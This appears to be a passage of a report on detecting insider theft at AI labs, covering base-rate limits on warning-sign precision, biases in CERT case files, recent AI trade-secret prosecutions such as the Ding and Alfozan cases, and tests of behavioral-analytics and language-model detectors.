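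Better data on thieves would not change this much, because there is a ceiling. Write H for "this person is a harmful insider" and S for "this person shows the indicator". The people who are both cannot outnumber the people who are harmful insiders, so

P(H|S) = P(H and S) / P(S) ≤ P(H) / P(S).

An indicator's precision is at most the base rate divided by the share of staff who show it. If 10 percent of staff resign and one in 1,000 is a thief, resignation has a precision of at most 1 percent, even if every thief resigns. A single indicator would be right more than half the time at this lab only if it appeared in fewer than ten of the 5,000 staff. Financial stress, bad reviews and divorce are all far more common than that.

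The ceiling is helpful because a lab can calculate it without studying any thieves, using only a guess at the base rate and a count of its own people who show the indicator.

### Who is missing from the files

In *A System Dynamics Model for Investigating Early Detection of Insider Threat Risk* (2013), CERT researchers Moore, Mundie and Collins acknowledged that past studies did not show how often the warning signs occur in workplaces where nobody is planning an attack. They assumed that the signs occur "quite often" there, and proposed comparing saboteurs with a matched group of ordinary employees. They expected that many harmless people show either a worrying behavior or a technical warning sign, but that few show both within a year. The paper describes the study's design but reports no results.

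The researchers chose to study sabotage because they believed its behavioral signs were more likely to be genuine than those of other insider crimes. If they were right, case files are a weaker guide for AI labs, which worry mostly about theft.

Moore and colleagues also showed why employers are tempted to collect behavioral indicators anyway. In a quick analysis of 60 CERT cases, about three-quarters of the indicators were behavioral. They estimated that an average organization would pass only 9 percent of these to its analysts, compared with 88 percent of the technical ones. In a simulation, passing on 90 percent of the behavioral indicators instead of 9 percent cut the time to detection from about 63 weeks to 33. In a real company, though, managers who reported ten times as much about future saboteurs would presumably also report far more about other employees.

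Even with a comparison group, the files would cover only insiders who got caught. Suppose 50 of 100 thieves drink heavily, and their drinking makes them careless, so investigators catch one in five of them but only one in 20 of the others. The investigators would catch ten heavy drinkers and two or three other thieves. About 80 percent of the caught thieves would be heavy drinkers, close to the share with alcohol problems among the 24 spies, although heavy drinkers make up only half of all thieves. A lab that relied on the files would overrate drinking as an indicator and keep missing the other thieves, who were already harder to catch.

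Investigations also add to the list of indicators. After an arrest, agents interview the spy's family and colleagues, go through years of records, and find debts, odd trips and quarrels. They don't examine the spy's harmless colleagues this way. The case of Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside the Defense Intelligence Agency, shows how much identifying indicators depends on hindsight. Shaw and Sellers list her reported departure from a Pentagon meeting during a crisis as an example of concerning behavior, yet the critical path's developers have since cited her as an insider who operated without attracting attention.

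A few studies have included a comparison group of some kind. *Methods and Metrics for Evaluating Analytic Insider Threat Tools* (2013), by Greitzer and Ferryman, describes a test of software that infers personality from word choice. The researchers added writing by six notorious people to emails from 167 ordinary senders. Three were spies or traitors (Aldrich Ames, Anna Chapman and Benedict Arnold), and the others were Ted Kaczynski, Anders Breivik and Adolf Hitler. All six ranked at or very near the top for neuroticism and for lack of conscientiousness.

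A program that could only tell office email from other kinds of writing might have matched this result, because other differences also set the six apart. Arnold wrote in the eighteenth century, Chapman's sample was 82 words long, and none of the six was sending routine office email at the company in question. Greitzer and Ferryman concede these differences and present the test as a demonstration of a statistical method.

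The critical path's developers have run a more relevant pilot with a scored version of their model. Employees known to be good averaged 14.8 points, people referred for investigation averaged 27.0, and known insiders from old files averaged 51.7. The model predicts this order. But the known insiders had already been fully investigated, which tends to uncover whatever the score counts, and the averages do not show how far the groups overlap. A lab would need to know how many good employees scored above 50.

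### A model tested against human resources staff

Greitzer and colleagues built their model at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy research lab. The model uses twelve indicators that a manager could observe without a personality test, including disgruntlement, trouble accepting criticism, anger, disengagement, disregard for authority, self-centeredness and absenteeism.

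Researchers asked human resources staff at one institution how common each indicator was. When the staff answered in probabilities, their estimates were too high, so the researchers instead asked how many cases they would see in a year among about 4,000 employees. The resulting estimates were that serious disgruntlement affects 2.5 percent of employees in a year, disregard for rules 7.5 percent, and extreme self-centeredness 10 percent. These estimates rely on memory and a single institution, but they are still valuable because they describe an ordinary workforce, which the case files do not.

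The HR staff then judged the risk posed by 110 invented employees with different combinations of indicators. The researchers used these judgments to train a Bayesian network, a model that combines the probabilities of several linked facts. For the main test, they recruited ten new raters, nine from HR and one line manager, and asked them to sort 24 more invented employees from "no concern" to "highest concern". One of these employees, Adam, missed out on an assignment he badly wanted, held a grudge about it and began to break company rules.

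The researchers trained the Bayesian network on nine raters at a time and used it to predict the tenth rater's scores. Its predictions accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in those scores. Counting the indicators accounted for only 25 percent, so the raters thought some indicators mattered more than others. A weighted sum did almost as well as the network, at 59 percent.

The raters mostly agreed, but not always. For one invented employee, who was disengaged and under stress, two raters gave scores of 1 and 2 and two others gave 73 and 74, on a scale that ran into the nineties. At a real company, whether this employee came under suspicion would have depended on who worked in HR.

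None of this tests whether the indicators predict theft, since the employees were fictional. The results show that a model can reproduce the opinions of HR staff. If HR staff share a mistaken picture of thieves, they will agree with one another and the model will match their judgments. Greitzer and colleagues said that a proper test would record the indicators for several years without using them and then compare them with what people did. Such a study would be slow, because if one employee in 1,000 steals each year, a workforce of 4,000 would take more than 12 years to produce 50 thieves.

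The HR estimates allow a rough check on the false positives. The model gave noticeably higher scores to anyone with at least one of the five most serious indicators, and Greitzer and colleagues suggested that this gap might be a natural threshold for closer monitoring. If the five indicators are independent, about 20 percent of staff, or 800 people out of 4,000, show at least one in a given year. If the indicators overlap as much as possible, 300 people still do. At the 20 percent rate, the threshold would select about 1,000 of the invented lab's 5,000 staff, so its precision could not exceed 0.5 percent even if all five thieves were among them. Using serious disgruntlement alone would raise that ceiling to 4 percent.

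### What known cases say about the base rate

Every ceiling in this section assumes that one employee in 1,000 is a thief. Known cases suggest a much lower figure. CERT collected about 3,000 cases in 20 years, or 150 a year. If all of them took place in the United States during that time, in a workforce of roughly 150 million, the rate was one known case per million workers per year. At that rate, a lab with 5,000 staff would have one known case every 200 years on average.

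That figure is a lower bound on insider crime of all kinds, and the true figure is probably much higher. CERT does not claim to have every conviction, and many employers would rather dismiss a thief quietly than go to court. Moore and colleagues wrote that the frequency of insider attacks is generally unknown because organizations fail to detect them, fail to report them, or cannot tell who was responsible. Dividing the number of convicted spies by the number of people with security clearances would also give a lower bound, since undetected spies would be counted only among the clearance holders.

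The 150 million workers are also the wrong denominator for a lab, because most of them have no access to anything a foreign state would pay for. If only one worker in ten has access to something worth stealing, and only one theft in 100 ends up in the collection, the rate among people with access is 1,000 times higher, or one in 1,000, which is the figure for the invented lab. If fewer thefts go undetected, the rate might be one in 10,000 or 100,000.

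This uncertainty about the base rate matters more than any of the indicators. The hypothetical lab's yearly test is far better than anything the case files can support, but if the base rate were one in a million, only about one in 11,000 of the people it flags would be guilty, instead of one in 12.

A lab could try to measure its own base rate by thoroughly investigating employees chosen at random. But if it investigated 300 people and found no thief, it could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 1 in 100. To rule out rates above about 1 in 1,000, it would have to investigate about 3,000 people, more than half of this lab's staff, and find no thief.

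## Warning signs in the AI trade-secret cases

Few of the insiders in those collections worked on AI. Over the past decade, though, American prosecutors and companies have accused engineers of taking secrets from AI developers, self-driving car projects and chip teams. The court papers often describe who first noticed something and when, so a lab can compare its own indicators with what happened at similar companies. The papers vary in reliability. A guilty verdict or plea settles most of what happened, unless a judge later overturns it. An indictment or criminal complaint contains allegations that prosecutors still have to prove, and a civil complaint is one company's version of events.

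### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. On January 29, 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on 14 counts, half of them for economic espionage and half for stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trial evidence showed that Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. The pages described the chips and networking hardware in the data centers where Google trains large AI models, along with the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

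Ding was building a second career at the same time. Around June 2022 he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese technology company. According to the 2024 indictment, he spent about five months in China from October 2022, partly to meet investors. By early 2023 he was founding his own AI company in China and acting as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a government talent program in Shanghai.

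Anyone who saw all these facts together would have been alarmed. Google had some of them in its logs and could have found others on the internet, but it did not connect them for a year and a half. Two thousand pages in eleven or twelve months is about eight pages per working day, far too few to trigger a rule that looks for mass downloads. According to the indictment, Google had data-loss-prevention software that logged certain transfers out of its network, and an automated tool that analyzed badge and login records. Prosecutors said Ding prepared the files in a way that helped him avoid immediate detection.

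According to the indictment, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account on about December 2, 2023. Google's monitoring detected this, and a company investigator questioned him on December 8. Ding said he wanted a record of his work at Google and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted any company information in his possession, and he did not mention the earlier uploads.

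Ding's explanation was believable, since many innocent engineers keep a record of their work for a promotion or a future job application. The signed statement was even weaker evidence, because guilty and innocent employees alike would sign it. Ding kept his access for another three weeks. The Justice Department says he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He sent his resignation on December 26, so he seems to have downloaded them after the interview.

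Around December 29, Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing the month before as the chief executive of his own company. It suspended his access, locked his laptop and searched his network activity history, where it first found the uploads that had begun in May 2022. The evidence had been in Google's logs for up to 19 months, but nobody had had a reason to look.

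Security staff also reviewed video of a building entrance. Badge records showed Ding in a US office on three days in December when he was in China, because someone else had used his badge. Taken alone, those records would have wrongly helped to clear him.

The December alert was therefore correct, but the inquiry that followed still missed most of the theft. Investigators could search an employee's full history after every such alert, but at the invented lab, with its daily test, that would mean opening the histories of up to 1,100 innocent people each year. A smaller step would be to check whether the person's explanation is true. Ding said he had no plans to leave, and a search for his name and "CEO" might have cast doubt on that, depending on what the conference had published.

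Reviewing the logs of people who resign, as CERT advises, would have caught only part of the theft, because most of Ding's copying ended about eight months before he resigned. Even the longer, 90-day review would have found only the December files, not the year of earlier uploads, unless an analyst had become suspicious enough to check older logs.

On August 20, 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions, ruling that there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria upheld the seven theft counts. Ding's lawyers had argued that prosecutors failed to prove any of the charges beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's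 *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Such a theft should worry other companies more than a brilliant plot would, because it went undetected for so long at a company with Google's resources.

The court had scheduled sentencing for September 1, and each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. By October, Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. That month, the US government announced sanctions on his company and on four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup investor, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Anyone who compiles cases from the January press releases will record Ding as a convicted spy and study the indicators of the wrong crime.

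### The self-driving car cases

Self-driving cars run on AI, and several older prosecutions concern engineers who worked on them. Two of these engineers pleaded guilty.

Xiaolang Zhang worked on Apple's car project. In April 2018 he resigned after returning from paternity leave, during which he had visited China. He told his supervisor that he wanted to move to China to be near his sick mother and that he would work for XMotors, a Chinese electric car company. According to the FBI's complaint, the supervisor thought he was being evasive and called in Apple's security staff. They found that his network activity had risen steeply in the days before the meeting, and camera footage showed him removing hardware from a lab while on leave. FBI agents arrested him at San Jose airport that July, and he pleaded guilty in 2022.

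It is ordinary for a young engineer to take parental leave, visit family abroad and start a new job. The inquiry began with a manager's impression of a conversation, and an impression like that may well be wrong about other people. The logs and the video then gave Apple firmer evidence. Because Apple was searching the records of one person who was about to join a competitor, a steep rise in downloads was stronger evidence than it would have been in a search of the whole workforce.

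Anthony Levandowski led work on sensors at Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. In December 2015 he downloaded about 14,000 files, and in late January 2016 he resigned to start a self-driving truck company that Uber soon bought. Waymo said its suspicions grew in December 2016, when a supplier mistakenly copied a Waymo employee on an email about an Uber circuit board that looked like Waymo's design. A forensic review of old logs had reconstructed the downloads. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a single document and received an 18-month sentence, then a presidential pardon in January 2021.

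Levandowski made his large download about six weeks before he resigned. A review of his previous 90 days of activity when he left would have found it, but a 30-day review would not have gone back far enough.

Two other Apple engineers who were charged made no such admissions. In January 2019, a coworker saw one of them, Jizhong Chen, taking photographs in the car project's restricted workspace and reported him. According to the FBI, Apple then found that he had copied more than 2,000 files to a personal drive and had applied for a job at a Chinese competitor. He had recently received a poor performance review. Chen pleaded not guilty.

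Prosecutors allege that Weibao Wang accepted a job with a Chinese company's American subsidiary in November 2017, more than four months before he told Apple he was leaving. Apple discovered his heavy use of sensitive files when it reviewed access logs in May 2018, a few weeks after his last day. By the time prosecutors announced charges in 2023, Wang had gone to China, so no court has tested the allegations.

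Apple's evidence in these three cases consisted of an awkward resignation, a coworker's report that Chen was photographing a restricted workspace, access logs and video. The coworker's report was probably the most informative on its own, because few harmless employees take such photographs. It also required no monitoring software.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The most recent case began with a physical device rather than a computer log. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, started work as an engineer at OpenAI in July 2025. On about September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier.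 The recorder's contents were encrypted.

Camera footage showed Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery, although he had no authority to use it or to attend the meetings there. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarizes what prosecutors say happened next. On October 5 he entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day he left a bag unattended in another room. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder. FBI agents arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI dismissed him that day.

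Prosecutors have charged Alfozan only with using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications, not with stealing trade secrets. He pleaded not guilty on November 6 and faces up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said the arrest came as a surprise, Forlini (2026) reported in *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*.

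Prosecutors also allege that, before the recorder was installed, Alfozan repeatedly used a workplace tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms, room sizes and calendars, and used his wife's account with an AI chatbot to research how to build a recorder. Questions about meeting rooms would have been useless as an advance warning, because anyone organizing a team meeting asks them. Questions about building a covert recorder are much rarer, but an employer doesn't normally see what an employee types into a relative's account.

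OpenAI said it used its own AI models to understand the recorder and identify who had planted it, and that no model weights, source code or customer data were taken (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). So software played some part in the investigation, but only after staff had found the recorder.

Finding the recorder made the camera footage far more useful. Suppose video shows 40 people near such a room in the days before staff find a recorder, and one of them planted it. Before any other evidence, each has a 1 in 40 chance of being the culprit, whereas the chance that a random employee is an eavesdropper is perhaps one in many thousands. If 30 of them had meetings in the room and the culprit did not, the chance for each of the other ten rises to 1 in 10. Anyone who then comes back to look behind the television becomes a very strong suspect,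 because hardly anyone except technicians and cleaners has an innocent reason to do so. The hidden recorder worked like one of the honeypots that RAND's experts doubted, whether or not OpenAI intended it to.

Without the recorder, the same footage would have been almost worthless as an indicator, because employees walk past executive conference rooms all day. A security team that investigated everyone who did so without an invitation would soon have a long list of false positives.

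In November, prosecutors also alleged that Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). The company's logs might have supported these allegations. If they are true, at least one of the signs was a kind that data-loss-prevention software is designed to catch. But the published accounts of how OpenAI identified him start with the recorder. The allegations are also consistent with OpenAI's October statement, because a company has many confidential files besides weights, source code and customer data.

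The main dispute is whether there was any foreign involvement. At a hearing on October 19, Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held because of a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court. Prosecutors had cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, Al-Monitor reported in *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They had also found one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for October 12, and said the Saudi government had originally paid for his wife's and son's tickets. Prosecutors alleged that the two later left on business-class tickets bought by a Saudi military official, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The defense replied that the official is the wife's brother-in-law, and that she left because of a visa problem and planned to come back to support her husband.

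At the same hearing, Tse questioned a letter from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles that offered to pay the whole bond, and compared it to a blank check. But on November 24 he ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said. AFP reports in *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) that the complaint does not allege spying, although senior intelligence and law enforcement officials had presented the arrest as a matter of national security. The trial is set for January 20, 2027, according to Constantin's later article, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

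The Saudi connections may be weak evidence of insider risk. Contact with a Saudi official is probably very rare among OpenAI's staff as a whole, but it may be much less rare among Saudi engineers, some of whom will have relatives in government or the armed forces. Within that group, the likelihood ratio could be close to 1. Investigators who compared a Saudi engineer with all staff would end up suspecting people for their nationality, a danger already illustrated by failed prosecutions of academics with foreign ties.

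One-way tickets raise the same problem. Anyone who moves home from abroad is likely to buy one, and employers rarely see their staff's private bookings. Ding also had one, according to his indictment, for a flight to Beijing two days after his last day at Google. The tickets mattered in court as evidence of whether the two men would flee, which is a separate question from whether they had taken anything.

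### Hundreds of files and a messaging service

Google's monitoring appears to have worked faster in a case that prosecutors brought in February 2026 against three Silicon Valley engineers, including Samaneh Ghandali, who had worked on chips at Google. The US Department of Justice alleges that while working there she transferred hundreds of files, some containing trade secrets, to an outside communications platform. Google's security systems detected the activity, and the company cut off her access in August 2023, according to prosecutors. They say she then signed a statement that she had not shared the company's confidential information with outsiders.

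The indictment alleges that the defendants also took material from other technology companies, destroyed files to hide their actions, and photographed computer screens. The allegations are untested, and the chips were for phones rather than AI data centers. But if prosecutors are right, a bulk transfer through a messaging service was conspicuous enough for software to catch, unlike Ding's slow copying.

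Prosecutors describe photographs in the cases of Chen, Alfozan and Ghandali. Photographing a screen doesn't move a file, so data-loss-prevention software has nothing to detect. The log may show that the employee opened the document, but that is usually part of the job. Banning phones in the most sensitive rooms would prevent some of this, though many employees would dislike it. Elsewhere, the only practical way to detect it may be for a coworker to see someone taking pictures.

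### Claims between companies

Employers can sue without meeting the standard of proof for a crime, and their complaints present the evidence in the worst light for the person who left.

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. According to the complaint, Li copied confidential files from a company laptop to a personal system in late July, shortly before resigning to join OpenAI, and had recently sold about $7 million of xAI stock. xAI said that it discovered the copying when it reviewed security logs in August, and that Li admitted taking files when its representatives met him. A judge issued a temporary restraining order in September 2025, but such an order only limits what a defendant may do for the time being. It doesn't decide whether the claims are true.

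If xAI's account is correct, log analysis worked better here than in any of the other cases, but it detected the files' removal about two weeks after the resignation, too late to prevent it. Stock sales would be a poor indicator at any AI lab whose shares have risen sharply, because so many innocent employees sell some shares when they can.

The 2026 dispute between Apple and OpenAI shows how a defendant can explain the same sort of evidence. Apple has made trade-secret claims involving two former employees, Liu and Tan. In its answer, OpenAI said that Apple encourages staff to use personal iCloud accounts for work, and that this makes it hard for departing employees to separate their own files from the company's. It added that Apple escorts them out at once, leaving too little time to return devices and hand over files. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Says Apple Has Only Itself to Blame in Trade-Secret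 Fight* also reports Liu's explanation that any access to Apple documents after he left was to help former colleagues, who kept contacting him. Tan, who had spent 24 years at Apple, said he returned his prototypes and kept only non-confidential material, such as a checklist for departing employees.

These explanations come from interested parties, as do the claims. But OpenAI's point about iCloud shows that an indicator's value depends on how common the behavior is among harmless employees. If 60 percent of them keep work files in a personal cloud account, finding such files has a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, even if every thief does the same. At a company that forbids the practice, where perhaps 2 percent of harmless staff do it anyway, the ratio could be as high as 50. An employer can therefore make an indicator much more useful by giving staff a convenient approved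 way to work, and can greatly weaken it by encouraging behavior that it later treats as suspicious.

Liu's explanation suggests the simpler measure of closing every account on an employee's last day. The company then does not need to work out whether a former employee opened a document to steal it or to help a friend.

### The cases side by side

The table summarizes court papers and press accounts about each case. Only the first three rows rest on a conviction or guilty plea.

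| Person and company | Conduct | Signs on record | What led to discovery | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | May 2022 to December 2023 | Uploads to personal accounts, outside executive roles, long stay in China, resignation | An upload alert in December 2023 caught the last files; news of a conference appearance led to the rest | Convicted of theft, espionage counts overturned, appealing |
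| Zhang, Apple | April 2018 | Surge in network activity, trip to China, resignation | Supervisor's suspicion at the resignation meeting | Pleaded guilty |
| Levandowski, Google | December 2015 to January 2016 | Mass download, resignation, competing company | Log review and a supplier's misdirected email, 2016 | Pleaded guilty, pardoned |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | September and October 2026 | Presence near a restricted room, questions about rooms, alleged uploads and photographs | Recorder found about September 30, then camera footage | Pleaded not guilty, trial set for January 2027 |
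| Ghandali, Google | Up to August 2023 at Google | Transfer of hundreds of files to an outside platform | Google's security systems, August 2023 | Charged |
| Chen, Apple | Up to January 2019 | Photographs, files on a personal drive, poor review, job application | Coworker's report, January 2019 | Charged, pleaded not guilty |
| Wang, Apple | Up to April 2018 | Undisclosed job offer, heavy use of sensitive files | Log review after departure, May 2018 | Charged, went to China |
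| Li, xAI | July 2025 | Copying to a personal system, stock sale, resignation | Log review, August 2025 | Civil suit |
| Liu and Tan, Apple | Around and after departure | Access after leaving, retained materials | Unclear | Civil claims, disputed |

In the table's fourth column, something other than log analysis led to the main discovery in five of the eight cases with a known trigger, if Ding's conference appearance counts. With only eight cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 24 to 91 percent, with 95 percent confidence, even if they were a random sample of all thefts. They aren't a random sample, because the table, like CERT's files, leaves out every theft that nobody discovered or took to court.

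Even a single case can disprove a general claim, and Ding's shows that a large company with good logs can fail to promptly notice a year of uploads to a personal account. Another lab could replay a similar pattern of slow copying on its own systems to test whether it triggers an alert. Alfozan's case, if prosecutors prove it, would show that a lab can have excellent controls on its weights and still fail to protect the contents of a conversation.

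None of the cases reveals a false-positive rate. When Google's software flagged Ding's upload in December 2023, it may have flagged two other employees that month or 2,000. The indictment would read the same either way, because prosecutors have no reason to describe employees whom investigators cleared. Apple's supervisors must also have had uneasy conversations with other departing employees that prosecutors had no reason to describe. A lab that added every sign in the table to its monitoring rules would catch more thefts like these, but it would also flag much of its staff, since most people eventually resign and many have relatives abroad.

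Even sensitivity is hard to read from the table, because it depends on whether it is measured per thief or per harmful user-day. If Ding uploaded files on 50 days and the software flagged one of those days, its sensitivity was 100 percent per thief, in a sample of one, but only 2 percent per harmful user-day. Both figures are accurate, and the low daily rate explains why he could keep uploading for so long.

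The cases also give some indication of the base rate. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has employed about 140,000 people on average over the past decade. Levandowski, Ding and Ghandali amount to three convicted or charged employees in about 1.4 million employee-years, or one in 470,000. At that rate, a lab with 5,000 staff would see one known case about every 94 years. OpenAI has had a few thousand employees for only a few years, so its single charged engineer implies a known rate dozens of times higher. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI because any company picked for having just had a case will show a high rate. It also depends on detection, since OpenAI's known rate would be zero if that one case had gone undetected.

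Finding out how many harmless people a rule flags requires running it on a population in which the guilty are already known and counting everyone else it flags.

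## Controlled tests of behavioral analytics

Researchers have created such populations by simulating a whole company, planting fake thefts in a real company's logs, or asking volunteers to play thieves.

### How a detector scores a day's work

A behavioral analytics system starts with logs of logins, file access, email, web visits and removable drives. Software groups the records by person and period, often into user-days. In *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection*, Elbasheer and Akinfaderin (2025) used login sessions instead, because a longer period can hide a small change. They reduced each session to 35 values, many of them counts of the person's actions.

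Counts leave out much of the information in activity logs, so some systems retain more of it. *INSIGHT-LLM* (Song and Zheng, 2025) derives four descriptions from the logs: what messages say, their emotional tone, the order of events, and the network of links between people and files. To record the order, it gives each type of event a number, multiplies that number by 24 and adds the hour. If copying a file is type 3, a copy at 2 a.m. becomes 74. In pilot experiments, models that used only one description missed some kinds of threat or did badly overall.

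The software then works out what is normal for each person. Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation*, use a moving average that gives the newest count a weight of 8 percent and the old average 92 percent. If x is the current count, μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the person's activity usually varies, then

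score = |x − μ| / σ.

Suppose an engineer opens 40 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10. Opening 100 files gives a score of 6, but opening 50 gives only 1. If the engineer opens 50 every day from then on, a daily moving average rises above 45 in nine days. After a month or two, 50 files a day is normal. Someone who copies a few pages a day, as Ding did at Google, may never get a high score.

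A peer baseline compares a person with others in the same role. Unlike a personal baseline, it doesn't flag a whole team for working late before a launch. But it is less useful for an engineer whose job nobody else does.

Finally, the lab either sets a threshold and reviews everyone above it, or ranks people and reviews the top few. Ranking keeps the workload fixed, but somebody is always at the top of the list, even in a month when nobody steals anything.

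### CERT's simulated company

Many researchers test their detectors on artificial logs from CERT, the Carnegie Mellon program that also collects case files. Release 4.2 covers 1,000 simulated employees over 17 months and contains about 32.8 million events. Seventy of the employees carry out 7,323 malicious events, or about one event in 4,500.

Malicious events are rare in the data, but 7 percent of the workforce is malicious over the 17 months. That is about 5 percent a year, 50 times the rate at the invented lab. At that rate, a real lab with 5,000 staff would have almost 250 thieves a year. CERT made other releases with far fewer, such as release 6.2, in which five of about 4,000 employees are malicious. That is close to the invented lab's one in 1,000.

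Elbasheer and Akinfaderin used several releases, and their results show how much precision depends on the mix of malicious and harmless users. They trained a model to reproduce harmless sessions, expecting it to reproduce malicious ones badly. A second algorithm, an isolation forest, then picked out the users with unusual errors. On a test set from release 4.2 with 70 malicious and 30 harmless users, the system flagged all 70 malicious users and one harmless user, so its precision was 99 percent. On a set from release 6.2 with five malicious and 120 harmless users, it flagged all five malicious users and ten harmless ones, so its precision was 33 percent.

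The researchers worried that so few malicious users could skew the results, so they built a more balanced set of 174 malicious and 210 harmless users. The system caught 173 of the malicious users and flagged 12 of the harmless ones. The balanced set gives a steadier estimate of sensitivity, but it removes the main difficulty of the real task, which is that malicious users are rare.

The table applies those two error rates to a population in which one person in 1,000 is malicious. F1, a common summary score, combines precision and sensitivity (called recall in machine learning). It equals 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity), and a perfect detector scores 1.

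| Measure | Balanced test set | One malicious user in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious share | 45% | 0.1% |
| Sensitivity | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| False-positive rate | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 94.3% |
| F1 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Precision | 93.5% | 1.7% |

At the invented lab, this system would flag all five thieves and about 285 innocent people. The false-positive rate is based on only 12 false positives, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 10 percent, which would put precision between about 1 and 3 percent. Accuracy hardly changes between the two columns.

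### Scores that hide a poor detector

F1 falls sharply in the table only because the calculation uses a realistic base rate. F1 can also hide false alarms when researchers apply it to only one stage of a system. *OrgForge-IT*, the benchmark in which two language models received identical scores for their verdicts, simulates 51 days at a company. The models first decide whom to escalate, then give a verdict on each person they escalated. The main comparison has two guilty employees, one disgruntled and one malicious.

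DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B each accused the two guilty employees and one innocent one. Their precision was 2/3 and their sensitivity 1, which gives an F1 of 0.80. The benchmark also includes records of 48 innocent employees from before any wrongdoing began. DeepSeek flagged one of them, or 2.1 percent, and Llama flagged 39, or 81.3 percent. The F1 score for verdicts does not count these 48 employees, although in a real company an analyst might have read the messages of all 39 whom Llama flagged.

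The innocent employee whom both models accused, Chris, was the victim of a phone scam. The malicious employee called him, and minutes later someone logged in to his account from an unfamiliar device. Eight of the ten models tested treated this as evidence against Chris. The other two, Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6, cleared him because his normal work had continued on his usual devices that day. The test shows that a detector can flag a real attack and still blame the wrong person, but with only two guilty employees and one victim, it is too small to rank the models reliably.

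Another common score is the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious case ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025), in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, had a language model generate 385 log messages, four of which contained signs of an insider threat. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o both found all four in each of three runs. The researchers called Sonnet's average AUC of 0.994 strong and GPT-4o's 0.960 good. But Sonnet also flagged between 35 and 42 harmless messages per run, and GPT-4o flagged between 165 and 174. Precision averaged 9.4 percent for Sonnet and 2.3 percent for GPT-4o.

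Sonnet's accuracy was about 90 percent, lower than the 99 percent it would have had by flagging nothing. On a second set of 385 messages with no threats, Sonnet flagged 45 and GPT-4o flagged 177. Both models are old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

A detector can have both a high AUC and low precision, because precision depends on one threshold and AUC covers all of them. An AUC of 0.994 means that, on average, only two or three of the 381 harmless messages rank above a real threat, so a stricter threshold might have removed most of the false alarms. However, Gelman and colleagues' formula for each message's score uses the true answer, which no detector would have. Unless this is a misprint for the model's predicted answer, their AUC figures may be far too high.

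Even a genuine AUC of 0.994 would be less impressive at the scale of a lab. If a system ranked the invented lab's 5,000 staff this well every day, on average about 30 innocent people would rank above a thief. Analysts would have to review all 30 before reaching the thief, and they would review just as many on days when nobody was stealing.

### Requiring a second kind of evidence

Kausar and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms with a system that confirms an alert only if the person's score passes a threshold and at least two kinds of evidence, with enough combined weight, support it. They tested it on part of CERT's release 4.2, which they mistakenly describe as real company data. This part covers 252 users and 76,622 user-days, of which 966 are malicious.

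A simpler system, based on rules and thresholds, produced 79.72 false flags a day. The new system produced 6.32, a reduction of 92 percent. But it caught only 81 percent of the malicious users, while the simpler system caught all of them.

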